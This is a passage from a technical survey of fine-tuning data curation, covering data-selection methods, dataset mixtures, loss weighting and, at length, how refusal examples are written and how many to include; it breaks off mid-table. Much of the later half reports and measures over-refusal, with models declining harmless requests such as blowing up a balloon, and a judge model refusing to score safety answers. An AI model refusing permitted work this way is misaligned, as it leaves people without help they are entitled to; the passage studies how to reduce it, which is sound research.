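IFD and LESS each did worse than the worst random draw in three of the four columns. DiverseEvol, which repeatedly adds the examples furthest from those already chosen, and ZIP, which looks for subsets with little repetition, did better, but neither beat random selection consistently. A statistical test found none of the six methods significantly better than random selection. With so few benchmarks, such a test would miss a small advantage, so the range of the random draws is more informative. A single random baseline can also mislead, since the average varied by up to 2.4 points between random draws.

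The researchers' own method, choosing long examples, beat every random draw with Llama 3 but not with Qwen2. A set of 10,000 long examples also contains more training tokens than 10,000 average ones, so the comparison was not quite equal.

In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) used smaller pools, of 15,000 to 196,000 examples, and an older model, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Across more than 60 set-ups, DEITA was the only method that consistently beat random selection, and only on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval. The ranking of methods changed with both the budget and the benchmark. On Dolly, IFD came first with 5,000 examples and last with 10,000. Scores on AlpacaEval and IFEval were at best weakly correlated, and at the largest budget the correlation was close to negative. A developer therefore has little reason to expect a method that won on one benchmark to win on another.

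The comparison by Ivison and colleagues is the largest. For the first two result columns below, they selected 10,000 examples for each of seven tasks and trained a separate model for each task. For the last column, they trained one model on a single selection for all seven tasks. The random scores are averages of three runs, and the others come from single runs.

| Selection | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
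|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| LESS | 44.2 | – | – |
| Embedding model (GTR) | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

LESS beat random selection on the small pool, but running it on the large one would have taken too much compute. IFD and perplexity did worse than random selection in every setting and got worse as the pool grew, while RDS+ improved. IFD favoured ShareGPT's conversations with ChatGPT. The model trained on the 326,000 examples it selected scored 57.4 on AlpacaEval but only 17.0 on the reading test SQuAD, where random selection scored 81.5. SQuAD gives high scores to short answers that match a reference, which a model trained mainly on chat may not produce.

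### Why the results disagree

Pool size explains part of the disagreement. Ten thousand examples are the top 5% of a pool of 200,000 but the top 0.17% of a pool of 5.8 million. Garbled text and mismatched pairs are most likely to collect at the extreme end of a difficulty score, so selecting by difficulty picks up more of them in a larger and messier pool. Moving toward the extreme end of a similarity score instead yields closer matches to the target. This account fits the results of Li and colleagues, in which even IFD beat random selection in five of six combinations on small, fairly clean pools. Both 2026 methods have so far shown gains only on pools of this size, and neither of the large-pool studies tested DEITA.

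The targeted methods (LESS, the embedding model and RDS+) also used information that IFD and perplexity did not, because their queries came from the same benchmarks as the test questions. Ivison and colleagues tested how much this mattered for RDS+ by taking queries from other sources. With queries from WildChat, its score in the last column fell from 50.9 to 47.8, about the same as balanced random selection. With Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, it scored 50.4. But an unsuitable target can do more harm than having no target. When they repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 and the pool behind Tülu 3, RDS+ scored 67.3 with Arena Hard queries, while balanced random selection scored 74.7. The Arena Hard queries made the model better at chat but much worse at reading comprehension.

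The same point helps explain why LESS performed poorly in 2024. Xia and colleagues wanted a general assistant, so they used 1,000 random examples from the pool as the target. LESS was therefore selecting examples that resembled the pool as a whole, as a random sample already would.

Targeted selection works when developers can say what the model will be used for and have examples of that use. There is only weak evidence that any score can pick out generally good examples from a large, mixed pool.

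### The cost of selection

Scoring a pool can cost more than training on it. Diddee and Ippolito estimated that training on all 52,000 Alpaca examples costs about $16. Scoring them costs $13 with GPT-3.5, $34 with DEITA and $111 with IFD, before any training on the selection. On their largest pool, DEITA was cheaper than full training ($130 against $216), but IFD still cost almost twice as much as full training. Xia and colleagues abandoned a far more expensive method, NUGGETS, which would have needed over 2,000 hours on 40 GPUs.

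Ivison and colleagues estimate the computation from the number of parameters, *N*. Running a model on a token takes about 2*N* operations and training on it takes about 6*N*. With two passes of training, *P* examples in the pool and *D* in the selection, all of equal length, their estimates come to the following per token of example length:

| | Selection | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 12*ND* |
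| RDS+ | 4*NP* | 12*ND* |
| LESS | 18*NP* | 12*ND* |

Training on the whole pool would take 12*NP*. By this estimate, selecting examples with RDS+ takes a third as much computation as full training, and selecting them with LESS takes one and a half times as much as full training, so LESS can never save computation on a single project with these settings. Selecting 10,000 examples from 5.8 million with RDS+ takes about 190 times as much computation as training on those 10,000. Selecting 2.5 million takes about three quarters as much computation as training on those 2.5 million.

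A developer who selects examples at random could use the computation saved to train on more of them. Compared with that option, RDS+ was worth the extra computation only from about 326,000 examples upwards. A smaller model can do the scoring. Eight models of various sizes averaged 61.9 when trained on data selected using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 63.0 using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Developers can also reuse scores and gradients across several projects, which reduces the computation needed for each.

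### Comparing whole datasets

Developers choose between published datasets more often than between single examples. *OpenDataArena* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, compares more than 120 of these datasets. The lab fine-tuned the same base models on each dataset with standard settings and tested the resulting models on 22 benchmarks, in over 600 training runs. It also scored the prompts and responses in each dataset and looked for properties that correlated with high performance.

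Response properties predicted performance better than prompt properties did. Prompt complexity had almost no relationship with the results. Average response length had a rank correlation of 0.81 with performance in mathematics and 0.40 overall, but −0.29 in programming. The developers conclude that detailed reasoning makes better training data. They may well be right, but these are correlations between whole datasets, and the datasets with the longest responses differ in other ways. OpenThoughts3, for instance, averages more than 14,000 tokens per response because it contains reasoning traces. Its advantage could come from the teacher or the kind of problem as well as the length.

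The best dataset for one model may not be the best for its successor. The rank correlation between the datasets' results on Qwen2.5 and on Qwen3 was 0.90 in mathematics, 0.35 in science, 0.28 in programming and −0.32 for general data. The developers think Qwen3 had already learned the material in the general datasets. They also restricted this analysis to the best datasets in each field, which tends to lower a correlation because small and partly random differences decide the order. Even so, a developer should not assume that the best general dataset for an older model is still the best for a new base model.

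Very small datasets gave the largest gain per example but rarely the best final score. LIMO, a small set of mathematical reasoning examples, made Llama 3.1 worse at mathematics. These results agree with the earlier evidence that a thousand examples are not enough to teach skills.

The developers also traced where the datasets came from. Seventy leading datasets led back to a network of 411 datasets with 941 links between them, so combining several popular datasets may add less variety than expected. Some contained test questions, including a mathematics dataset that included the benchmark Omni-MATH and a programming dataset that included LiveCodeBench. Anything built from these datasets may contain the same questions. A dataset can therefore rank highly partly because models trained on it have memorised the answers.

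### Proportions in published recipes

Tülu 3 uses 939,344 examples chosen from sources that contain about 4.8 million. Grouping the counts Ivison and colleagues list for each source shows how much the final mixture differs from the available data.

| Kind of data | Share of available examples | Share of Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60.3% | 35.6% |
| Programming | 3.0% | 15.1% |
| General chat | 5.3% | 12.4% |
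| Safety and refusals | 5.7% | 11.8% |
| Older language tasks, science and tables | 21.1% | 11.2% |
| Many languages | 4.0% | 10.6% |
| Precise instructions | 0.6% | 3.2% |

Most of the change comes from one source. OpenMathInstruct 2 has 2.6 million examples, and the developers used 50,000 of them.

In the fine-tuning data for the Olmo 3 model that answers directly, roughly 14% of examples are real chats, 11% are tool use, 9% are Python programming and 6% are instructions with precise constraints. The share of precise instructions is about twice that in Tülu 3, which had no separate source for tool use. In Rufus-Air, the open recipe from 2026, mathematics and coding agents make up 18.8% of the examples.

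Published recipes often leave out the experiments behind such proportions, as Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing It in Post*, point out. The available comparisons suggest that proportions have a clear effect on particular skills and a smaller one on the average. Ivison and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on 939,000 examples from the Tülu 3 sources, chosen in four ways:

| Selection | GSM8K (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval (chat) | Average of seven |
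|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 81.2 | 76.4 | 75.6 | 74.6 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 76.0 | 87.2 | 72.4 | 74.7 |
| Official Tülu 3 mixture | 74.3 | 83.8 | 71.9 | 73.3 |
| RDS+ | 77.6 | 83.8 | 80.2 | 76.1 |

The plain random draw is about 60% mathematics, like the pool, and it did best on mathematics and worst on programming. Balancing the sources reversed this and left the average almost unchanged. The official mixture did worse than both random draws on these tests, but its developers had other aims, including safety, which none of the seven benchmarks measures. On the older and more lopsided Tülu 2 pool, where one source supplies 71% of the examples, balancing raised the average by three points without scoring any examples.

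Djuhera and colleagues used a Llama model to label every example in Tülu 3's data and in SmolTalk, a set of about 1.04 million examples designed for small chat models. Tülu 3's data is 95% single-turn, while 70% of SmolTalk is multi-turn. SmolTalk also has about three times the share of editing, creative writing, brainstorming and advice. Llama 3.1 averaged 51.4 over 14 benchmarks after training on SmolTalk and 50.3 after training on Tülu 3's data. Tülu 3's data was better for programming (58.5 to 54.5 on HumanEval). The two were almost equal on GSM8K, so SmolTalk's many conversations did not harm math performance.

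The researchers then took a sample of 100,000 examples from each and combined only those with the highest ratings for prompt and response, which left about 80,000. Llama scored lower on HumanEval and IFEval after training on this selection than after training on either sample. The filter had changed the mix of request types. Requests for information, for example, made up 12% of the selection, compared with 20% to 25% of the original samples. Adding back 3,000 slightly lower-rated examples from the categories that had shrunk raised GSM8K from 66.6 to 69.5 and HumanEval from 48.8 to 51.2, a gain of four problems, but IFEval did not recover.

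Applying the recipe to the full datasets produced TuluTalk, which has 808,000 examples and an average score of 51.6. It narrowly beat both source datasets on all five models tested. The main comparison does not include a random mixture of Tülu 3 and SmolTalk, so the gain may come from combining two complementary datasets more than from the filtering. The smaller experiment is more useful to a curator because it shows how filtering for quality can unintentionally change the mix of requests. Setting a quota for each kind of request before filtering avoids this.

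### Counting examples or tokens

The shares above are fractions of examples, but the loss is usually averaged over tokens. In a dataset with 1,000 refusals of 100 tokens each and 1,000 reasoning traces of 10,000 tokens each, refusals are half of the examples but only about 1% of the response tokens (100,000 of 10.1 million).

If the loss is the average over all response tokens, it is approximately

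$$L = 0.01\, L_{\text{refusals}} + 0.99\, L_{\text{traces}}$$

A given improvement on the traces then lowers the loss about a hundred times as much as the same improvement on the refusals. If the developer instead averages the loss within each example and then across examples, traces and refusals each get a weight of 0.5, and each refusal token counts a hundred times as much as each trace token. The same dataset can therefore amount to two very different mixtures, depending on how the training code averages the loss.

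Developers can easily overlook whether their software weights examples equally or by length. They often process a few examples at a time and add up the gradients before each update. Ivison and colleagues, for instance, processed one example at a time and updated the model after every 128. In that setup, every example counts equally if the software averages the loss within each step, but longer examples count more if it divides the total loss by the number of tokens in the whole update.

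Whether to average the loss by example or by token depends on the dataset. Averaging by example gives a one-word answer as much weight as a long proof. Averaging by token gives short responses little weight, though their share of the effect on the model can be larger than their share of the tokens. Refusals resemble one another, so their gradients push the model's parameters in similar directions, and a model can learn a common opening phrase from relatively few tokens. Long reasoning traces contain many tokens that the model already predicts well and that add little to the loss.

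To give the refusals equal weight in a token average, a developer could multiply their loss by 100 or show each one 100 times as often. That much repetition would risk memorisation, so a moderate increase in weight, or more varied refusals, is probably safer. Real mixtures are less extreme, but the imbalance is still large. In Rufus-Air, the examples for mathematics and coding agents are about four times as long as the others on average, so they supply almost half of the training tokens. To reproduce a recipe, another developer would need to know the token counts and how the code averages the loss, as well as the number of examples.

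## Refusal examples: how they are written and how many to include

Safety examples make up 11.8% of Tülu 3's data. How often a model refuses depends partly on that share, but also on the choice of prompts and the wording of the refusals. To build a refusal set, developers write a policy on what the model should decline, collect prompts that the policy covers, write a response to each one and check the results.

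### What to decline

OpenAI's earlier policy on wrongdoing required the model to refuse any prompt that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or that looked too much like one that did. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a newer policy that focuses on the response instead of the prompt. Its central test is whether the response provides "meaningful facilitation", which means making a harmful act materially easier. Step-by-step guidance and troubleshooting for a crime fail this test, while a broad overview of how car thieves work passes. If a user announces a plan to blow up a building, the model refuses even questions that the policy would otherwise let it answer.

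A model may have reasons other than harm to decline a request. *The Art of Saying No* (Brahman, Kumar et al., 2024) introduced CoCoNot, a dataset that also covers requests that are incomplete, have no definite answer, exceed the model's abilities or treat the model as a person. If a user asks for a summary of an attached report but there is no attachment, the model should ask for the file. If a user asks about the model's childhood, it should explain that it is an AI. A stock refusal would be useless in both cases, so each kind of request needs its own kind of response.

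### Collecting the prompts

Many harmful prompts come from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. For *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) took 2,000 questions from a red-teaming dataset published by Anthropic and had GPT-3.5 turn them into instructions. For example, "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide.

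Some questions in such a collection are harmless. In a related set of supposedly harmful questions, Bianchi and colleagues found "Why does Breaking Bad suck?" Pairing that question with a refusal would train the model to over-refuse. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) removed the prompts unrelated to safety before reusing the data from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*.

### Four kinds of response

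Take a user who asks how thieves steal cars with keyless entry. A demonstration could respond in any of these ways:

| Kind of response | Example |
|---|---|
| Flat refusal | I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. |
| Refusal with reasons | I can't explain this, because the steps would help someone steal a car. |
| Redirection | I can't explain this, but I can suggest ways to protect your own car. |
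| Partial help | Thieves often relay the signal from a key inside the house. A shielded pouch for the key prevents this. |

*ALTSTEER* (2026) reports that research has been moving away from flat refusals and towards the other three. The responses that GPT-3.5 wrote for Bianchi and colleagues were mostly refusals with reasons. By Kim and Kim's count, 1,922 of the 2,163 responses opened with a refusal and then explained it.

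OpenAI calls partial help "safe completion". The SFT examples behind GPT-5 use three kinds of response: a direct answer to a harmless request, high-level guidance if the policy restricts the subject but does not forbid it, and, in other cases, a refusal with a short reason and an alternative. The target also includes a reasoning trace in which the model consults the policy.

Yuan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two requests for the same electrical specifications, which would let someone ignite a pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3, trained to refuse based on the user's intent, answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise but refused outright when the wording was slightly more suspicious. GPT-5 declined to give the figures even for the neutral wording, but pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets and offered to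 draft a checklist for suppliers.

The RL stage after SFT reinforces this behaviour with a reward that multiplies two scores between 0 and 1, helpfulness *h* and safety *s*:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Suppose a detailed answer to a dangerous question scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A flat refusal with scores of 0.1 and 1 earns 0.1, and a safe overview with scores of 0.6 and 1 earns 0.6. The reward therefore favors the most helpful response that the policy allows.

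Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in the method of safety training. They compared them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each. The safe-completion version was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on plainly harmless and plainly malicious ones. Its safe responses were also more helpful. The two versions differed in both SFT and RL, and most of what is new is in the RL stage, so the demonstrations may explain only part of the improvement. The helpfulness scores also cover only responses that the grader judged safe, so the two averages come from somewhat different sets of responses.

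### Checking the examples

Bianchi and colleagues reviewed GPT-3.5's responses by hand to confirm that they were safe and appropriate. OpenAI removes examples with unsafe answers, using a second reasoning model with access to the policy. Either check could miss a polite, safe refusal of a harmless question. Catching that mistake requires someone to compare each refusal with its prompt and check whether the policy called for it.

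### Test sets for the two rates

Researchers measure harmful compliance using collections of plainly harmful requests, such as AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct. Other collections contain jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request or try to trick the model into answering it.

*XSTest* (2023) tests for over-refusal with hand-written harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as how to blow up a balloon. It attributes most failures to lexical overfitting, where the model reacts to particular words and ignores what the user is asking. *OR-Bench* (2024) generates such prompts automatically, which allows a much larger test. It counts any refusal as over-refusal if a safe and plausible answer exists. This includes refusals of borderline requests, such as a shop owner asking which shoplifting methods to look out for, so the measured rate depends partly on which borderline requests a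 developer's policy allows.

Responses can be hard to grade because some contain both a refusal and an answer. When Kim and Kim asked one model how to shoot a goal in football, it apologised for having no physical abilities and then gave some tips. Under a lenient automatic judge that counted such responses as compliance, one model complied with 81% of harmless XSTest prompts. Under a stricter judge the figure was 71%, which was closer to the 74% from human grading.

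Refusal rates on harmful prompts have the opposite problem, because a response that doesn't refuse isn't always harmful. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) had people examine 44 responses that did not effectively refuse harmful prompts. Of these, 25 were harmful, 9 mixed a refusal with some of the requested content, 6 were confused or irrelevant, and 4 steered the user towards something safe.

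A judge model can also refuse to score answers. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) found in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* that Claude would not score answers to two of the six safety questions in their chat benchmark, whatever the tested model had written. Their earlier reports had left these questions out of the average without mentioning it.

### The first safety mixtures

In 2023, many open instruction-tuned models complied with harmful requests because their training data contained few or no refusals. Bianchi and colleagues took 20,000 examples from Alpaca and added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, or 0.5% to 9% of the total. They fine-tuned two LLaMA models and one Falcon model on each mixture. A few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the data, made the models substantially safer with no significant loss on standard benchmarks. With too many safety examples, the models began to decline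 harmless questions such as "How can I kill weeds?"

The measurements were rough by current standards. The over-refusal test had only 50 prompts. One of the two automatic measures of harm was a model trained only on red-teaming conversations, and it often scored helpful responses as harmful.

Meta made safety a much larger part of development for *Llama 2* (2023), a family of models with up to 70 billion parameters, collecting data specifically for safety and running rounds of red-teaming. Human raters checked its responses to about 2,000 adversarial prompts for safety violations, and it generally did better than other open models, though Meta acknowledged that its content standards probably favoured its own models. A test made up of adversarial prompts also cannot reveal over-refusal. *XSTest* found plenty of it in one configuration of Llama 2, which dismissed the question of how to blow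 up a balloon as "not meaningful".

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, repeated Bianchi and colleagues' recipe on three newer base models, training each on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 harmful prompts with safe responses from GPT-4o, so safety examples made up 4.8% of the data. The table shows how often each model responded unsafely to 938 harmful prompts and how often it declined harmless ones.

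| Base model | Unsafe responses | XSTest declined (250 prompts) | OR-Bench declined (1,319) | CoCoNot declined (379) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% | 27% | 28% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5% | 34% | 66% | 13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7% | 21% | 41% | 6% |

The same data made the larger Qwen model much safer than the smaller one, but also more than twice as likely to decline OR-Bench's harmless prompts. The over-refusal rate also depends heavily on the test. Llama 3 declined 6% of the harmless prompts from CoCoNot and 41% of those from OR-Bench, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

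### The effect of the opening sentence

Kim and Kim asked whether the wording of refusals causes over-refusal. They combined 1,024 general examples from Alpaca with 256 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote every safety response into a standard form: one short refusal sentence, then at least two sentences of reasons. It then produced several variants with as few other changes as possible. One variant moved the refusal sentence to the middle, and another moved it to the end. Others left out either the refusal sentence or the reasons.

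The last two variants differed in how specifically their reasons referred to the request. For a prompt about making counterfeit money, the specific version says that counterfeiting money is illegal, while the generic version says that "this kind of behavior" is illegal.

Kim and Kim fine-tuned four base models of seven to nine billion parameters on each variant, with ten passes through the data. These are the compliance rates for Llama-3.1-8B:

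| Safety responses in training | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) | XSTest (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence, then reasons | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Refusal sentence in the middle | 3% | 3% | 58% | 52% |
| Refusal sentence at the end | 2% | 4% | 60% | 54% |
| Refusal sentence only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Reasons only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
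| Generic reasons | 3% | 2% | 66% | 60% |
| Specific reasons | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |

Removing the opening refusal sentence from the training examples raised one model's compliance with harmless XSTest prompts from 39% to 71%, and naming the specific concern raised it to 80%. The other three models improved by 24 to 28 percentage points without the opening refusal. Adding reasons after the refusal sentence did not reliably help, and three of the four models answered fewer harmless prompts than when they were trained on the refusal sentence alone.

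The improvement came with a small rise in harmful compliance. On MaliciousInstruct, compliance rose from 2% to 6% for Llama and from 0% to 6% for Mistral, which reached 8% with specific reasons. Part of this rise may come from the judge, which sometimes counted vague or indirect responses as compliance. When GPT-5.1 graded the same responses, the differences between training with and without the opening refusal were at most three points and went in both directions. On four benchmarks that include jailbreaks, Llama's average harmful compliance was 20% without the opening refusal, 21% with it, and 25% after training on the refusal sentence alone.

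A likely explanation is that the model can easily predict a fixed opening without understanding the request. The same few words follow every harmful prompt in the training data, so the model can lower its loss by producing them whenever the prompt contains a word like "kill". To predict a refusal that says counterfeiting money is illegal, it has to use what the prompt is about.

Several more experiments support this account. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of the reasons in every safety example, compliance with XSTest's harmless prompts fell from 71% to 44%. The phrase has nothing to do with refusal, but it probably became a marker for safety examples because it appeared only in them. When they replaced the standard refusal with 15 differently worded ones, compliance was 55%, which is better than with a single fixed sentence but worse than with none.

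In another experiment, they added the refusal sentence only when the prompt contained a chosen word, such as "shoot". The model then complied with 72% of harmless prompts containing "shoot", down from 88%. Compliance also fell for the other four words they tried, and the effect spread beyond the chosen word. Compliance with harmless prompts about money fell from 60% to 42% even when the chosen word was "drug", "kill", "steal" or "shoot". Each word had 50 test prompts, so the smallest of the five drops, for "kill", was a difference of three prompts.

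The length of the reasons does not explain the results. Kim and Kim cut the reasons to a single sentence, about as long as the refusal sentence, and the models still over-refused much less than those trained on refusal sentences. The pattern also held for models from 2 to 72 billion parameters and for safety sets of up to 2,048 examples.

However, safety examples made up at least 20% of the data in these experiments, far more than in Bianchi and colleagues' best mixtures, and training repeated each one ten times. A fixed opening may do less harm in a large dataset with few refusals. Responses that give only reasons can leave users unsure whether the model has declined. A curator who wants an explicit refusal could put it after a specific reason and vary the wording, though nobody has tested that exact combination.

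### Training on refusals alone

Zbib and colleagues took five models, four of which already followed instructions, and trained them only on refusals. They then tested the models on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful Arabic prompts written by people. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts each model refused.

| Training steps | ALLaM-7B | Fanar-9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
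|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.3 | 29.2 | 10.4 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 30.0 | 46.3 | 26.5 | 9.5 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 99.9 | 96.0 | 100.0 | 15.7 | 18.4 |
| 30 | 99.9 | 96.8 | 100.0 | 82.8 | 85.4 |
| 100 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 94.9 |

Ten training steps of 32 examples each, or 320 refusals in total, were enough to make three of the models decline almost everything. This is expected because the loss trains a model to reproduce the target responses, and every target was a refusal.

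### Mixtures of refusals and helpful answers

Adding helpful answers prevented the collapse, but the five models needed different amounts. Each cell of the next table shows the percentage of harmless prompts declined, followed by the percentage of harmful prompts declined. Ideally, the first number is low and the second is high.

| Model | Before training | 30% refusals | 20% refusals | 5% refusals |
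|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 19.4 / 86.2 | 28.1 / 94.7 | 25.8 / 94.7 | 17.7 / 92.4 |
| Fanar-9B | 28.8 / 74.7 | – | 13.3 / 86.8 | 8.6 / 79.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.6 / 79.6 | 35.9 / 95.5 | 34.9 / 96.2 | 26.1 / 93.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5 / 71.1 | 35.3 / 96.3 | 32.4 / 95.8 | 22.6 / 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3 / 69.9 | 30.6 / 96.0 | 27.8 / 95.8 | 18.8 / 92.0 |

When refusals made up 5% of the training data, Fanar declined far fewer harmless prompts than before training, while Llama and both Qwen models declined more than twice as many as before. Zbib and colleagues then looked for the lowest over-refusal among runs that declined at least 90% of harmful prompts. Four models met this target with 5% refusals. Fanar needed 20%, and even then met it in only two of three runs.

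Infosys took a similar approach for Mify-Coder, a small programming model described in *State-of-the-Art Small Language Coder Model* (2025). Its developers started with a high share of harmful prompts, found that the model declined too many harmless requests, and reduced the share to one harmful example for every four general ones.

Menezes and colleagues tested different proportions more systematically on Manacá, a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. After ordinary instruction tuning on 291,223 examples, the model refused only about 1% to 3% of harmful requests. Three attempts at preference training, two of them on an earlier version of the model, did not fix this, so the researchers added a second SFT stage with 1,539 refusals.

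The researchers first combined the refusals with 145 helpful answers to harmless requests and 200 general examples. The model declined all 16 harmful test prompts, but also half of the 34 harmless ones. Raising the number of general examples to 1,700 cut over-refusal to 23.5%, but the model still declined some requests for help with a friend in crisis. After the researchers added more examples of that kind, over-refusal fell to 11.8%. In a larger final test, the model declined 97.2% of 218 harmful prompts and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones.

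For the scan itself, they fixed the number of refusals at 1,539 and of helpful answers at 280, and changed only the number of general examples:

| General examples as a share of the data | Harmful prompts declined (of 16) | Harmless prompts declined (of 34) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 11 |
| 40% | 15 | 3 |
| 50% | 14 | 2 |
| 60% | 15 | 4 |

Over-refusal fell steadily as the share of general examples rose to 50%, and then increased again. The increase was only two prompts in a single training run, so it may well be chance, as the researchers acknowledge. The drop from eleven prompts to two or three is more convincing. However, adding general examples also increased the amount of training, and the 60% mixture was more than twice as large as the 10% mixture. The scan therefore cannot separate the effect of the proportions from that of extra training on ordinary requests.

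### Why no percentage works for every model

Published percentages often refer to different totals. In Manacá's final recipe, refusals were about 44% of the examples in the second SFT stage but about 0.5% of those in both stages combined. Neither figure is directly comparable with the 3% from Bianchi and colleagues, who trained a base model on all the data at once. Shares of examples can also differ greatly from shares of training tokens.

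How long a model trains can matter more than the share of refusals in its data. After ten steps on refusals alone, Qwen2.5-7B declined 92.0% of harmful prompts and 18.4% of harmless ones. Zbib and colleagues' best mixture for that model, with 5% refusals, gave nearly the same rates, 92.4% and 18.6%. Training on refusals alone is far riskier, though, because another twenty steps raised over-refusal to 85.4%. Over-refusal also changed with training length in mixtures. With 30% refusals, ALLaM's rate fell from 39.9% at step 50 to 19.5% at step 200.

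The effect of a given share of refusal examples depends on the rest of the data, especially whether it includes harmless prompts that look harmful, and on how the refusals are worded. Kim and Kim raised Llama's compliance with harmless XSTest prompts from 39% to 80% while keeping the share at 20%.

A share of refusals that works on one kind of prompt can fail on another. Zbib and colleagues trained models on refusals in Modern Standard Arabic and then tested them on Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters. Qwen2.5-3B declined 92.8% of harmful prompts in the main test but only 34.8% of those in Arabizi. A larger share of the same refusals might not fix this, since the data lacks examples in that script.

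The right share of refusal examples depends on which errors a developer will accept. For Qwen2.5-7B, the lowest over-refusal rate in any run was 18.6% when the target was to decline 90% of harmful prompts, and 27.3% when the target was 95%. Developers of a public chatbot for medical questions and of an automatic content moderator could reasonably choose different targets.

Zbib and colleagues therefore recommend first setting targets for both rates, then trying several mixtures on the model in question and repeating the best ones with different random seeds, judges and forms of the language. The tests also need to be large enough to distinguish the mixtures. With 34 harmless prompts, one changed answer moves the over-refusal rate by about three percentage points, while with 10,823 prompts the sampling error is below one point.

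## Over-refusal and harmless prompts that look harmful

Changing the share of refusals in a dataset usually makes a model either less likely to refuse harmless requests but more likely to comply with harmful ones, or the reverse. To reduce both errors, the model has to learn to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones with similar wording, which researchers call pseudo-harmful prompts. Whether it learns this depends largely on which harmless prompts are in the data.

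### How a harmless word becomes a cue

Suppose a dataset contains the question "How do I blow up a house?" with a refusal as its target, and no other prompt contains "blow up". A model that refuses every prompt containing those words will have a loss near zero on this example, so nothing in training discourages the shortcut. In an example of this from Kim and Kim, Llama 3.1 declined to explain how to blow up a balloon after safety training with standard refusals, and recommended caution when handling balloons.

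Suppose the curator then adds the balloon question to the data, with a helpful answer. The two prompts differ only in their last word. A model that ignores this word has to give a refusal the same probability in both cases. The best it can do is 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.69 on the first word of each response. A model that uses the last word can give the right opening a probability of 0.99 in both cases, for a loss of 0.01. Training on the pair therefore discourages the shortcut. A single pair might only teach the model that balloons are safe, so a curator needs many pairs that differ in different ways.

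Kim and Kim also checked which words their models relied on by measuring how much each word in a prompt affected the model's uncertainty about how to begin its response. They inspected the results for 79 harmless prompts from XSTest. In the model trained on standard refusals, the influential words only sounded risky in 48 cases and were irrelevant in 24. In the model trained on reasons without a refusal sentence, the influential words reflected the actual request in 78 cases.

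Refusal can also spread without an obvious shared word. Lu and colleagues, who tested a standard safety mixture on three base models, describe how training on a refusal of one prompt, *x*, affects another prompt, *x′*:

$$\Delta P(\text{refusal} \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

*K* is large for two prompts when the same changes to the weights affect the model's output on both. The researchers estimated it for 25 harmful, 25 pseudo-harmful and 25 ordinary prompts. *K* between harmful and pseudo-harmful prompts was high at the start of training and stayed high, so teaching the model to refuse one kind also made it refuse the other. Training affected ordinary prompts too. Partway through, the probability that the model would refuse to describe how hurricanes form reached about 10%.

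### Harmless prompts matched to the refused ones

If the harmless parts of refused prompts become cues for refusal, a curator can extract those parts and pair them with helpful answers. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They define a refusal trigger as what remains of a harmful training prompt after its harmful intent is removed. They had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each prompt, then rewrite the prompt with only the changes needed to make it harmless. For example, a request for the steps to break into an office filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for the steps to open the cabinet and retrieve documents legally. If GPT-4o would not answer the new version, they repeated the extraction.

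A version of Llama 3 modified to refuse very little declined 3.6% of the triggers before safety training. It declined all of them after training on refusals alone, and 71.4% after training on a mix of refusals and harmless examples, with most of the weight in the loss on the harmless ones. GPT-4o also rephrased the triggers in three steps, each further from the original. After the same mixed training, the model declined 45.4% of the most distant versions, such as a question about safely obtaining documents from an office.

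To test the remedy, Xue and colleagues combined the refusals with 248 harmless examples built from the triggers and compared this with using about 22,000 examples from Alpaca. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts each model refused and the percentage of harmful prompts it did not refuse.

| Model and harmless training data | Koala, general requests (declined) | GSM8K, mathematics (declined) | OR-Bench, hard prompts (declined) | SORRY-Bench, harmful (not refused) | HEx-PHI, harmful (not refused) |
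|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, before training | 5.0 | 0.0 | 16.8 | 85.7 | 84.6 |
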